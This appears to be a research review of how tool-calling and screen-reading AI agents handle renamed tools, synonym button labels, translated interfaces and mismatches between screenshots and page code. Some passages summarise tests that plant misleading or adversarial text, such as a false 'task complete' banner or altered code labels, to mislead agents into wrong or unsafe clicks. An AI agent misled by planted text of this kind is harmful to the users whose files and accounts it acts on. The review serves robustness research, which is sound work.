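Names matter much more when they conflict with the description. Tajdini and colleagues wrote requests for the cheap or fast option, then gave the correct tool a new name and put the familiar name on a more expensive or slower copy. A version of Qwen2.5-3B with extra training in tool use answered 29.6% of the items correctly, compared with 59.7% when the names were neutral and the tools were in the same order. Qwen3.5-4B, without extra training, scored 83.1% with the misleading names, almost the same as on the ordinary test, so not all small models have this weakness.

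Lv and colleagues found a similar result. They kept a tool's familiar name but rewrote its description to forbid the old use, and added a new tool for that use. Their supervised model lost about half its accuracy, far more than it lost with synonyms. An agent that handles synonyms well can therefore still choose a tool by its familiar name when the description explicitly forbids that use.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that names matter. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) adds a calculated pattern to a model's internal activity to make it call a different tool. This switched the call in 187 to 209 of 210 cases on seven models when the tools had readable names, but worked at most twice with anonymous names. Patterns built from a tool's old name made a model produce the synonym for only a minority of pairs. The experiment tests only this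 steering method, so the models may still choose tools well under anonymous names.

### Reworded requests to agents that call tools

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, reworded the requests but kept the tool names unchanged. Across nine models and 200 test cases, accuracy fell by 8% to 19%. But 70% to 90% of the errors involved the values that the models passed to the tool, and many of these errors were harmless. For a question about the weather, the scoring accepted "Miami" and "Miami, Florida" but not "Miami, FL", the form used in the reworded request. The models were therefore probably much less sensitive to rewording than the drop in accuracy suggests.

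They also added about three related tools to each test case, which lowered accuracy by 1% to 8%. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 27% to 56% of the resulting failures in eight of the nine models, and 23% in the ninth. Similarly, a synonym that is harmless in a short list of tools may become confusing in a longer one, where another tool could fit the same word.

### From command names to button labels

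Like a test of button labels, these experiments test whether an agent understands a name or has memorized it. The main difference is that a text-based agent has to type the name. Much of the performance drop in the renaming experiments came from agents that apparently knew what to do but typed the old word. An agent that clicks at a pair of coordinates can't make this mistake in the click itself. Its planner could still use the old word in an instruction, but a grounding model might find the right button anyway, whereas the renamed environments rejected every old name.

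GUI agents are also likely to see more varied wording in training than the shopping agents did. In thousands of shopping recordings, the command for choosing something is always "click". A GUI agent trained on many applications will have seen "Delete", "Remove" and "Discard" on buttons that do similar things, so it should be less likely to memorize one of them. An agent trained only on recordings from a single company's software could see wording almost as repetitive as the shopping agents did.

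Buttons rarely come with a written description, which should make an unfamiliar label harder to interpret than an unfamiliar tool name, but a screen also provides clues through icons, position and neighboring text. The size of the losses in WebShop or SciWorld is therefore a poor predictor of the losses from relabeling a toolbar. The finding that training on fixed wording can increase dependence on that wording plausibly still applies to GUI agents.

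In WebShop, the agent types commands such as "click[xx-large]", where "click" is part of the command format and "xx-large" is the text of an option on the page. Gu and colleagues renamed "click" but left the option text, which is much closer to a button label, unchanged. A test of label substitution would keep "click" and change the option to "2XL".

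## Whole-task trials in applications with changed wording

A whole-task trial gives an agent a job, such as adding an event to a calendar, and checks at the end whether the agent has done it. Renamed labels can cause more failures here than in a test of one click. If new labels add a 2% risk of failure at each step, an agent that would otherwise always succeed will fail about 18% of ten-step tasks. Renamed labels can also cause fewer failures than in a one-click test, because an agent that opens the wrong menu may notice and go back.

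*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su et al., 2025) translated six small applications into German and ran agents on them. *RealGUINoise* (Wu et al.) added regional and colloquial language, among many other disturbances, to copies of real websites. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu et al., 2026) set an Android phone to French and ran programs that language models had written from recordings of agents. None of these papers reports what happens when a single English label is replaced with a synonym, so their evidence on label substitution is indirect.

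### Six applications in German

Ullrich and colleagues built a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor, all of which run in a browser. They wrote 15 short tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list or removing a saved place from the map. After each run, a program checks the complete state of the applications. Whatever steps the agent took, the run succeeds only if the requested change was made and nothing else changed.

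Seven agents attempted the tasks in eight versions of the applications, in more than 10,000 runs. One version was the default, and three changed only the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a hard-to-read font. The other four changed the text. One translated it into German, and the others added long descriptions, misleading descriptions or adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task was complete. The request was the same in every version and apparently in English. The table shows the average success rate over all tasks, in percent.

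| Model | Default | German | Long descriptions | Misleading descriptions | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Success rates for GPT-4o, Claude and UI-TARS did not visibly drop in the German version. The rate for Kimi-VL, a small open model, fell almost to zero. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA did so badly in English that their rates could not fall much further. The paper's summary gives Kimi-VL's range across versions as 63% to 4%. Those figures are higher than those in the table because they exclude tasks that the model never completed in any version.

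### How much of the difference could be chance

Ullrich and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind each figure. Dividing 10,000 runs among seven agents, eight versions and 15 tasks gives about 12 for each combination. The paper does report how much each model's results varied, which allows a rough check. When a run can only succeed or fail, the mean absolute deviation on a task equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. Half of that is the variance of a single run. Averaged over the tasks, this variance is 0.105 for Claude in English and 0.08 in German. With 12 runs per task, the standard error of the difference between Claude's two averages is

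√[(0.105 + 0.08) / (15 × 12)] ≈ 0.032

or about 3 points. Claude's rise of 7 points is then a little over two standard errors, but with only four runs per task it would be little more than one. It is also the largest change among Claude's seven altered versions, so it may well be chance. Kimi-VL's fall of 19 points is around five standard errors even with four runs per task, and chance is a poor explanation for it.

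Single tasks show much larger swings. Kimi-VL's success rate at opening a particular page fell from 93% in English to 0% in German, while Claude's at forwarding a message rose from 22% to 75%. These percentages suggest few runs, since 93% fits 13 successes in 14, 22% fits two in nine, and 75% could be three in four. With those counts for Claude, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a 22% probability of a result at least as extreme by chance. If the 75% was six in eight, the probability is still about 6%.

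For each model, Ullrich and colleagues give results for every version only on the task where its scores varied most, and the largest of 15 swings will often be partly due to chance. Claude also reached 100% on message forwarding with long English descriptions, so the rise in German probably has little to do with German words.

Despite these doubts, Kimi-VL's collapse is good evidence that a weak model can fail to open the right page when the words on the links change, at least when they change into another language. Even if the 0% comes from only three German runs, chance would produce such a result about 0.6% of the time. Opening a page is also the task that depends most directly on labels, since the agent only has to pick the right link.

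The scores of GPT-4o and UI-TARS stayed steady, but a loss of 2 or 3 points would be hard to detect with this many runs, so these results rule out only a large effect.

### Agents that open the wrong application

Ullrich and colleagues also recorded how often an agent went to an application or page unrelated to its task. They excluded the page-opening tasks from this measure.

| Model | Default | German |
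|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5% | 14% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 25% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3% | 31% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 23% | 21% |

An agent has to choose an application largely by its name, so these figures may reflect trouble with labels more closely than the success rates do. UI-TARS went astray nearly three times as often in German yet completed about as many tasks. Either it recovered, or it went astray mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway. Even when an agent recovers, the extra steps take time and cost money, and in some software a wrong turn can do harm.

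Changes that renamed nothing in the interface could lower success more than switching it to German. The dark theme cut UI-TARS's average success rate from 41% to 5%. When asked to remove a saved place, UI-TARS succeeded 93% of the time in the default version and always in German, but never in the dark theme or with long descriptions. The loss in the dark theme also depended on screen resolution. In a separate test, UI-TARS succeeded 6% of the time in the dark theme at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 61% at 1280 × 720.

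Qwen2.5-VL's results were even stranger. It opened the right page 6% of the time in the default version, 90% with long descriptions and 100% with misleading ones. Swings this large make it risky to attribute any single change in success rate to vocabulary, since some may come from where the extra text moved the links or from how the model processes a fuller page.

Ordinary variation between runs does not explain all of this. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation of results across the versions was more than twice that within one version. But that comparison pools all eight versions, so it gives no estimate for German alone.

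### What the German version changed

The paper does not list the strings that Ullrich and colleagues translated, and the meaning of the results depends on which ones they were. The calendar's settings file has one entry for the hint inside an empty field, such as "Event Title", and a separate entry for the field's accessible name. If they translated the hints but not the accessible names, an agent that read the accessibility tree would still have found English names there.

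UI-TARS received only a screenshot of the German screen, while the other models in the table also received the tree. The steady scores of GPT-4o and Claude are therefore weaker evidence than UI-TARS's steady score. Kimi-VL also had the tree, so its collapse suggests that at least some of the text it read had changed.

It is also unclear whether the translation covered the user's own data. A typical task is to remove "Answer emails" from the to-do list. If that item was translated into German along with the buttons, the agent had to translate its name as well as find the right control, and either step could have caused a failure.

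Smaller checks in the same paper are inconclusive. Ullrich and colleagues translated the contents of the to-do list into German, French and Spanish and asked three agents to add items. UI-TARS and GPT-4o with the accessibility tree succeeded every time in every language, while GPT-4o with screenshots alone never succeeded, even in English. The task was too easy for two of the agents and too hard for the third, so the test could not detect a moderate effect of language.

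Another check mixed English and German on the same screens. UI-TARS scored 67% with the mixture and 75% with German alone, while GPT-4o, given only screenshots, scored 0% and 11% respectively. These differences are small enough that one or two runs could account for them. If they held up, the result would be useful because half-translated software is common.

### Why translation is a harsher and less clean test

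A synonym usually affects one decision. If the file manager's "Delete" button becomes "Remove", the agent can still read "Share", "Rename" and "Move" and rule them out. In a German version, all four labels are in German, and an agent that knows none of them can't rule any out. It also has to read German menus, dialogs and error messages before and after the click, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

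Some of the possible errors would not arise in a synonym test. An agent on a German screen might conclude that the user wants German and type "Milch kaufen" instead of "Buy milk". An exact check of the to-do list would then record a failure even though the agent had understood every label. Ullrich and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but a tester could find out by reading the failed entries.

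A translation is easier in other ways. "Kalender" looks so much like "Calendar" that an agent could match the two without knowing German, and product names often stay in English. German software also uses "Löschen" for "Delete" so consistently that a large model has probably seen it on many buttons, while it may never have seen one labeled "Take out of this folder for good". A model that copes with German could therefore still have trouble with an unusual English paraphrase, so the German results don't set an upper limit on the loss from synonyms.

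A tester can remove part of the ambiguity by also translating the request, using the same two-by-two design that separates mismatched words from a difficult label. If Kimi-VL opened the right page when asked in German, the likely cause of its earlier failure would be the mismatch between the languages, and if it still failed, the likely cause would be poor knowledge of German. OpenApps already includes a few requests in French, such as one to save a place in the map, so the software can support this test.

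### Everyday disturbances on websites and phones

The agents in *RealGUINoise* are much newer. Wu and colleagues tested five agents on copies of sites such as Amazon, the BBC and Wikipedia, and two on Android applications, using 207 tasks in total. Claude Computer Use ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted its tasks three times in the normal version and three times with a disturbance.

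Every agent completed fewer tasks when something disturbed the interface. The most successful web agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. Two phone agents that both scored 40.0% on undisturbed software fell to 25.7% and 8.6%, so an agent's score on undisturbed software did not predict how much it would lose.

Wu and colleagues sort the disturbances into four groups. The losses below are relative, so an agent that completed 60 of 100 tasks would complete 44 after a loss of 26.7%.

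| Group | Examples or definition | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Slow loading, an incoming call | 35.3% |
| Logical | Misleading, ambiguous or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Behavioral | Menus that open on hovering, unusual scrolling | 23.1% |
| Visual | Small text, pop-ups, blurring | 16.0% |

Both the logical and visual groups include disturbances that change words. In the logical group, Dialect uses regional or colloquial language on the page. This is the closest thing in the benchmark to a paraphrase, although the altered words may be in articles and posts rather than on buttons. The visual group includes Language Swap, which imitates a browser's automatic translation of a page. The 26.7% for the logical group covers both paraphrases, which an agent that understands words should handle, and misleading labels, which may fool it. The 16.0% for the visual group covers a change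 of language as well as blurred pages and small fonts.

Wu and colleagues don't give separate success rates for Dialect, misleading labels or Language Swap. They report that losses for single disturbances ranged from almost nothing, for a blurred gray page, to 100%, for one page embedded in another, so the loss from Dialect could be far above or below its group's average.

Comparing the visual and logical averages needs care because the visual average includes the phone agents, but only the web agents faced logical disturbances. One phone agent lost 62.5% of its successes to visual disturbances, while OpenManus, the only agent that gets no image, lost 6.2%.

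The benchmark also lists unsafe actions for each task and records whether the agent avoided them. Claude Computer Use avoided them in 98.6% of normal runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones. Again, the published figure combines all the disturbances, so it doesn't show how often changed wording leads to a harmful click. Results from StressWeb, a related benchmark, don't show this either, because its "semantic" changes alter what a click does and leave the labels unchanged.

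### Stored programs on a French phone

Some systems store a successful procedure as a program so that they don't have to call a model at every step. Ming and colleagues had models write such programs from three recordings of an agent doing the same kind of task, for example adding a contact. When a new request arrives, a model extracts details such as the name and phone number, and the program does the rest without calling the model again.

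A stored program that searches for a "Delete" button by its exact text will fail to find it whether the label is changed to "Remove" or to the French "Supprimer". Translation would therefore be a fair substitute for a synonym test of such a program, but not of an agent that understands words.

Ming and colleagues tested six Android programs under nine changes adapted from two earlier benchmarks. One was B-MoCA, an early test from 2024 of phone agents under varied device settings, including language. Five of the changes were to settings: two font sizes, a lower display density, a dark theme and French as the language. The other four were interruptions, such as a notification or a permission dialog. The team counted only cases in which the program had worked under normal conditions, which excluded one program that never had.

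| Model that wrote the programs | Programs counted | Failures after settings changes | Failures after interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2 | 0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 2 | 10.0% | 83.3% |

The paper gives no separate failure rate for French, but the three programs by GLM and DeepSeek had an average failure rate of zero, so none of them failed in French. Qwen's two programs averaged 10%, which could mean that one of them failed every time in French. If both programs and all five settings count equally, that alone would produce a 10% average.

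The three perfect results are surprising if the programs searched for English text. The programs may have found the controls by internal name or position, or the applications may have kept some English labels when the phone was set to French. Without the programs' search rules and the French screens, we can conclude only that these procedures still worked after the language change. A program that searches for a visible word could still fail.

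It is more worrying when an agent does the task wrongly and no error message appears. Such cases made up 42% of GLM's failures, 13% of DeepSeek's and 29% of Qwen's. Ming and colleagues pool these figures across all conditions, including normal ones, so readers can't tell how many of these cases, if any, occurred in French.

In one failure under normal conditions, for example, a program for adding contacts left the on-screen keyboard open, which hid the phone-number field from the accessibility tree. The program then entered the number in the field for the type of phone, without detecting an error.

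When the system detects that a stored program has failed, it hands the task back to the agent. If "Delete" becomes "Remove" and the program finds no match, the agent can take over and will probably recognize the synonym. The danger is greater when the old label is reused on another control. Suppose a redesign renames the button that deletes a file to "Remove" and uses "Delete" for taking a file off the list of recent items. The stored program would click "Delete", get no error and report success, even though the file is still there.

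### Newer models and a possible synonym trial

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest models in OpenApps, showed no measurable drop in performance in German. Both are now old, so newer models should also handle common synonyms in short tasks, though this is a prediction. *RealGUINoise* has more recent results, for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they don't isolate the effect of wording. None of the three studies tested the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

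OpenApps would make a direct trial fairly easy to run, since each copy needs less than 10 megabytes of memory and starts from the same saved state. A tester could change "Event title" to "Event name" in the calendar, first in the hint, then in the accessible name, then in both. Renaming an application, for example from "Calendar" to "Schedule", would be a harder test, because an agent that chooses the wrong application starts in the wrong place.

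The existing 15 tasks would not be enough. Running each one 12 times gives only 180 results per version, and repeated runs of a task cover the same few labels. Adding tasks and synonym pairs would help more than further repeats. The tasks should also be longer, so that an agent encounters several renamed labels before it finishes. Ullrich and colleagues tried ten tasks that span several applications, and GPT-4o with the accessibility tree earned only 22% of the available credit in the default version. A trial with tasks of that length would need a stronger model, or the agent would fail too often in the original version to show the effect of a new label.

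## Studies of how vision-language models connect written words, images and meaning

Whole-task trials show whether an agent completes a task after the wording changes, but not how it finds the right control. To learn how, some researchers study the internal workings of vision-language models, which process images and text together and power most screenshot agents. Few of these researchers have studied buttons, so much of the evidence comes from photographs, drawn shapes and exam questions.

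### From screenshot to click

A vision encoder divides the screenshot into small patches and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). An adapter converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and they enter the model as visual tokens in the same sequence as the instruction's tokens. At each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, so information from a button's patches can reach the position of the word "delete" in the instruction. A typical grounding model then outputs the click coordinates one token at a time.

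The label "Remove" covers only a few image patches. The model may misread it, fail to connect it with deleting, or write the wrong coordinates. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a benchmark on the functions of interface elements, gives some evidence that locating an element and understanding it are separate abilities. Models trained specifically on GUIs were better at finding an element from a description, while large commercial models were better at describing what an element was for.

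Some attention heads seem to specialize in linking phrases to parts of an image. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) identifies a few heads that consistently focus on the part a phrase refers to. *GUI-AIMA* (2025), a grounding model that uses attention to choose where to click, weights its heads by how useful they are. Keeping only the top 30% of heads left accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 almost unchanged at 91.0%, while keeping only the bottom 30% cut it to 76.6%. Even the least useful heads could therefore find most targets, which suggests that the ability is spread across many heads.

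*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) proposed that the heads that read text in images work independently of those that copy words from the prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) instead found that the two groups overlap in two generations of Qwen models, and described reading as one use of a general copying mechanism. If that is right, such a model may easily find a label that repeats a word from the instruction. But the study concerned transcription, and nobody has shown that models use the same heads to choose a button.

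### Reading a label without using its meaning

Vision-language models usually read clear text in images well, but they may make less use of it than of typed text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images. InternVL3-8B solved 78.0% of a set of school math problems as text and 42.5% as images. It solved 87.9% when it transcribed the images and then received its own transcript as text, so it could evidently read the problems. Most of the seven models wrote far shorter answers when the questions were images, and skipped the working.

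Connecting "Remove" with "delete" takes much less reasoning than a math problem, so the loss for labels should be smaller. Still, a model may transcribe a label correctly without using its meaning to choose where to click. Models can also misread small labels. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), one strong model scored 3.1 points lower overall with text in images than with typed text, and 7.7 points lower when the text in the images was in 9-point type.

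### Things with names and things without

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested whether models see details that they can't put into words. In each item, one image had a marked reference, and the model had to find its match among four candidates in a second image, so guessing would score 25%. In photographs of bicycles, for example, the reference might be a pedal, which has a common name, or the joint between two frame tubes, which doesn't. Two other tasks compared celebrities' faces with invented ones, and circles and stars with random squiggles.

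The models answered directly or after writing out their reasoning. Shahgir and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for the reference with those for each candidate and picked the most similar candidate. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in percent.

| What the model had to match | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
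| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Faces it could name | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The last column uses whichever layer did best, so it somewhat overstates performance. Even so, the vectors usually held enough information to match the squiggles, but the model often failed to use it. The model did worse when it wrote out its reasoning, because it invented descriptions that didn't fit. Matching by vectors was also 7 points worse for object parts without names than for parts with names. With written reasoning the gap was 17 points, so visual difficulty explains only part of it.

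To see whether names appear inside the models, the team used the logit lens, which takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the final step that normally turns the last layer's vector into a word. The resulting word is a rough guide to what the vector represents, and is less reliable in early layers. For a drawing of a star, Gemma 3 12B produced unrelated words until about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and "star" by about layer 34, while for one squiggle it produced "legs".

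The team then taught two smaller models arbitrary names for ten squiggles. The test required the models to compare shapes in two images, which they had never done in training.

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary objects, such as "brick" | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| People, such as "John" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |

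Every kind of name helped, including meaningless strings. After the training, Qwen3-VL-2B would reason that the reference and candidate D were both bricks, so the answer was D. It was matching words, even though the images contained none. A correct match can therefore show that a model has given two things the same name without showing that it knows anything else about them.

Direct training helped too, as names had. When the team trained the same two models to match squiggles, both reached 98.7% on new squiggles and about 99% on small mazes, which they had never seen. A model trained heavily on interfaces may likewise have learned to compare icons by sight, so it may not share a general model's weakness.

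### Icons with and without labels

Shahgir and colleagues did not test icons, but their results suggest how agents might handle them. An unlabelled picture of a bin should be fairly easy for an agent because the model can name it, though the model must still connect "bin" to "delete", much as it would connect two synonyms. A floppy disk also has a name, but that name helps only if the model has learned that the picture means "save". An icon for a function specific to an unfamiliar program has no name, so an agent may fail to find it even when the vision encoder has captured its shape well.

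Changing "Delete" to "Remove" next to a bin icon should have little effect on a GUI agent, because the picture still shows the right function. The same change should matter more next to an unfamiliar icon, where the label is the only clue. A tester could check this by pairing each label with both a familiar and an unfamiliar icon.

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things they named. All 42 models they tested scored lower, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. Replacing each word with an image of the written word lowered scores much less, so the difficulty was mostly in recognizing what the pictures stood for rather than in handling images. People shown a sample of the pictures chose the intended concept about 90% of the time. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, against 25.5 for the rest, so agents built on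 such models may also interpret icons without text labels more accurately.

GUI benchmarks show a similar gap. In ScreenSpot-Pro scores listed in *GroundingPI* (2026), the grounding model GUI-Owl-32B found 62% to 84% of text targets, depending on the kind of software, but only 18% to 40% of icons. In an error analysis in *GUI-G²* (2025), icons accounted for 63 of 82 failures on ScreenSpot-v2. Icons are often smaller than text buttons, which makes them harder to click accurately, so their lack of written names can't explain the whole gap.

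Text elsewhere on the screen can draw an agent away from the right icon. *DiMo-GUI* (2025) reports that when a screenshot contains text related to the instruction, agents almost entirely ignore icons and choose the text, even if it does nothing useful. One agent kept choosing the word "Edit" until it was prompted to consider only icons. In the file manager, a heading such as "Deleted files" could similarly attract an agent if the delete button were an unlabeled bin icon. Relabeling the button "Remove" might have a similar effect, since the heading would then be the closest match for the word "delete".

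### How synonyms affect vision-language models in general

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) tested whether models could separate meaning from wording. Each image came with two correct captions that meant the same thing in different words, and a third that was wrong but shared more words with one of the correct ones. The models of the time did far worse than people. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) used the same captions to test GPT-4o and two smaller models that generate text. These models are now old, but the design is still useful for testing interface labels. For example, a test could put "Remove" on the correct button and "Delete history" on another, then ask the agent to delete a file.

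More recent results suggest that synonyms affect models' answers less than most other kinds of rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026) reworded questions about medical images and counted how often the models' answers changed. Synonyms changed 6% to 8% of answers, the lowest rate for any kind of paraphrase. Switching between asking about the presence and the absence of a finding changed the most answers, even though the meaning stayed the same. The overall rate of changed answers also differed by a factor of 11 between models, so an average for one group of models is a poor guide to another group.

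Single words can matter more when they appear without a sentence. In *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026), a model used words such as "dotted" and "striped" to pick out matching patterns. Combining each word with two near-synonyms lowered the average score from 0.635 to 0.512, where 1 is perfect. The score for "dotted" fell from 0.711 to 0.490 when "polka dotted" and "dot patterned" were added, while the score for "checkered" hardly changed. Some of the substitutes were poor. For example, "solid" has other meanings besides "plain". Button labels are also usually a word or two long, so this result may be closer to label substitution than the medical one, although an agent can also use the rest of the screen.

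Results also depend on how testers reword the text. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested robot-control models with two sets of reworded instructions, which gave conflicting results about how robust the models were. The paper does not combine the two sets of scores.

GUI training may make little use of a general model's knowledge of synonyms. For example, *T2T Technical Report* (2026) generates training descriptions with a prompt that requires the visible label exactly as shown and rules out any mention of the element's purpose. Training data that quotes labels in this way gives a model no practice with synonyms.

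### When the screen and the accessibility tree disagree

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, tested what models report when a page's screenshot and code don't match. They took real web pages and changed the text of one element in the code, for example from "Reservations" to "Budget Truck", but left the screenshot unchanged. The models then had to report what the screen showed.

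The main measure is how often a model switches to the wrong text once it also receives the code, counting only items it reads correctly from the screenshot alone. On 120 web items, this rate ranged from 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 75% for InternVL3-8B, with GPT-5.4 at 51%. People who saw both sources followed the wrong text only 3% of the time. When an icon conflicted with a text label on a phone screen, most of the general-purpose models kept to the screenshot.

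To find the cause inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues set the input vectors for the wrong text to zero. In 63% of the cases where the model had followed that text, it switched back to following the screen. Doing the same to an equal number of random tokens from the code changed only 3%. This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a change in accuracy, because it identifies the words that caused the error. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) examined conflicts between pictures and accompanying text, and traced similar errors to late layers, where the text overrides the visual information. But *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour and Aminnaseri, 2025) found that models favored text on simple questions and images on harder ones.

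These results suggest that an old label left in the code could override a new visible one, but naturally occurring mismatches on live websites rarely had this effect. When an element's accessible name differed from its visible label, four models reported the accessible name only 2% to 5% of the time. The code for these elements probably still contained the visible text, so the models could get it from both the code and the screen.

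An agent's output format can also affect whether it appears sensitive to a visible label. In another test, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B click the element with a given label after they had altered that element's text in the code. The model followed the altered code 11% of the time when it answered with coordinates, but 98% of the time when it answered with the element's text.

### What agents lose without screenshots

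*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. To check whether the agents used what they saw, the researchers repeated four of the experiments without screenshots, leaving only the page's text and a list of its interactive elements. Scores, which combine completion, accuracy and resemblance to human behavior, fell by 31% to 53%, and the drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

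Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the agents probably used screenshots to find their way around the interface. If the agents had needed them mainly to see the material in the experiments, the two picture-based experiments should have suffered most. But the score for spotting phishing emails, which were fully available as text, fell by 49%, more than the 43% for recognizing pictures. The largest drop, 53%, was in judging the direction of moving dots, which a single still screenshot can't show. The researchers caution that the check shows how one program, Browser-Use, uses screenshots, not what the models could do with them.

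The check therefore does not support the idea that agents read labels from the pixels. The labels were presumably still in the page text, but the agents did much worse anyway.

### From behavior to mechanism

The nonsense-label and exchanged-label controls help rule out an icon or a familiar position as the reason for a correct click. The model may still have only learned to pair the two words, much as Qwen3-VL-2B learned to call a squiggle "brick".

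Failures are just as ambiguous, because a wrong click can result from an error in planning, in reading the screen or in aiming, which *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) treats separately. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far clicks landed from their targets. ShowUI-2B hit 75.9% of the targets in ScreenSpot, and more than a third of its misses landed very close to the target. Tao and colleagues interpret such near misses as cases where the model identified the right icon but aimed badly. Similarly, a model in GUI-Perturbed named the right link and then clicked elsewhere. Tao and colleagues' interpretation is plausible when icons are far apart, but in a crowded toolbar, a click just outside "Delete" may be a deliberate click on "Move". Their method would still count it as a near miss because it checks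 the distance to the target first.

Some clicks recorded as failures have the intended effect even though they land outside the marked rectangle. A typical case is a checkbox that also responds to clicks on its label. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) therefore defines a correct click by its effect, which also rules out clicks inside the rectangle that do nothing.

A more direct test would change the model's internal vectors. A tester could run an agent on two screens that differ only in the label, then copy the vectors for the "Delete" patches into the run with "Remove". If this corrects the click, the label caused the failure, and repeating the copy at different layers would show roughly where the two runs diverge. None of the studies above did this with synonyms on buttons. Research on robot models is also at an early stage. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026)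 examines how different changes to an instruction affect such models internally, and reports no known earlier systematic study of the question.

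## Intervention studies of training, run-time checks and clearer interfaces

Developers can try to prevent errors from reworded labels by changing the model's training, the program that runs the agent, or the software the agent operates. Most fixes with published results target a related problem, such as reworded requests or badly aimed clicks, and their gains may not carry over to a "Delete" button relabeled "Remove".

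| Repair | Failure it addresses | What varied in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training on varied instructions | A grounding model that works only with certain wordings | The instruction |
| Training on altered pages | Dependence on a page's usual look | Styling, zoom and text size |
| Restating the request in the screen's words | No shared word between request and label | The instruction |
| Reading accessibility data first | Misread text and badly aimed clicks | Nothing (ordinary tasks) |
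| Checking a click before making it | A click on the wrong control | The position of the click |
| Checking the screen after acting | Unnoticed errors | Nothing (no separate measurement) |
| Consistent and matching names | Several names for one function, or two for one control | The quality of accessibility data, but not the names themselves |

### Training a model to write its own instructions

Shi and colleagues trained BiGrounder, their grounding model for varied descriptions, in two directions. The model learns to locate a target from a screenshot and an instruction, and to write an instruction from the screenshot and the target's location.

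In the first stage, supervised training, the general model Qwen3-VL-4B learns to reproduce given answers. The training data consists of 2.24 million forward examples and a reversed version of each, for a total of 4.48 million. If a forward example trains the model to predict the position of the Delete button from the instruction "delete this file", its reverse trains the model to predict the instruction from the position.

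The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 63,000 examples. Each one goes through four steps:

1. The model sees the target's location and writes four instructions for it, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each instruction with the one in the dataset, using a similarity measure called BERTScore. If the score is below 0.85, the dataset's own instruction replaces the new one in the next step.
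3. The model receives each instruction without the location and tries four times to find the target, which makes 16 attempts.
4. For an ordinary click, each attempt earns 0.1 for the right type of action and another 0.9 for hitting the target. Each written instruction earns a reward *R* that depends on its BERTScore *b*:

*R* = *b* if *b* ≥ 0.85 and at least one of the four attempts hit the target; otherwise *R* = 0

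Training then makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely. If all the answers in a group succeed or all fail, none scores above the average. This is presumably why the team kept only examples on which the model had succeeded with one, two or three of four instructions.

BERTScore matches each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, and it can give a high score to an instruction with a different meaning. One dataset instruction was to click a star to save the page. "Click the star to follow the repository" scored 0.86 against it, although it describes a different action on a different control. No attempt with that instruction found the target, so it received no reward. "Click the star to bookmark this webpage" scored 0.92 and kept its reward because it led back to the target. In a hand-checked sample of 300 written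 instructions, 27 were wrong. The BERTScore threshold removed only 5 of these. Requiring a successful attempt removed 25, but it also removed 13 of the 273 correct instructions.

Changing "save this page" to "bookmark this webpage" is close to a synonym substitution in the request, so the method can give agents relevant practice, but the label on the screen never changes.

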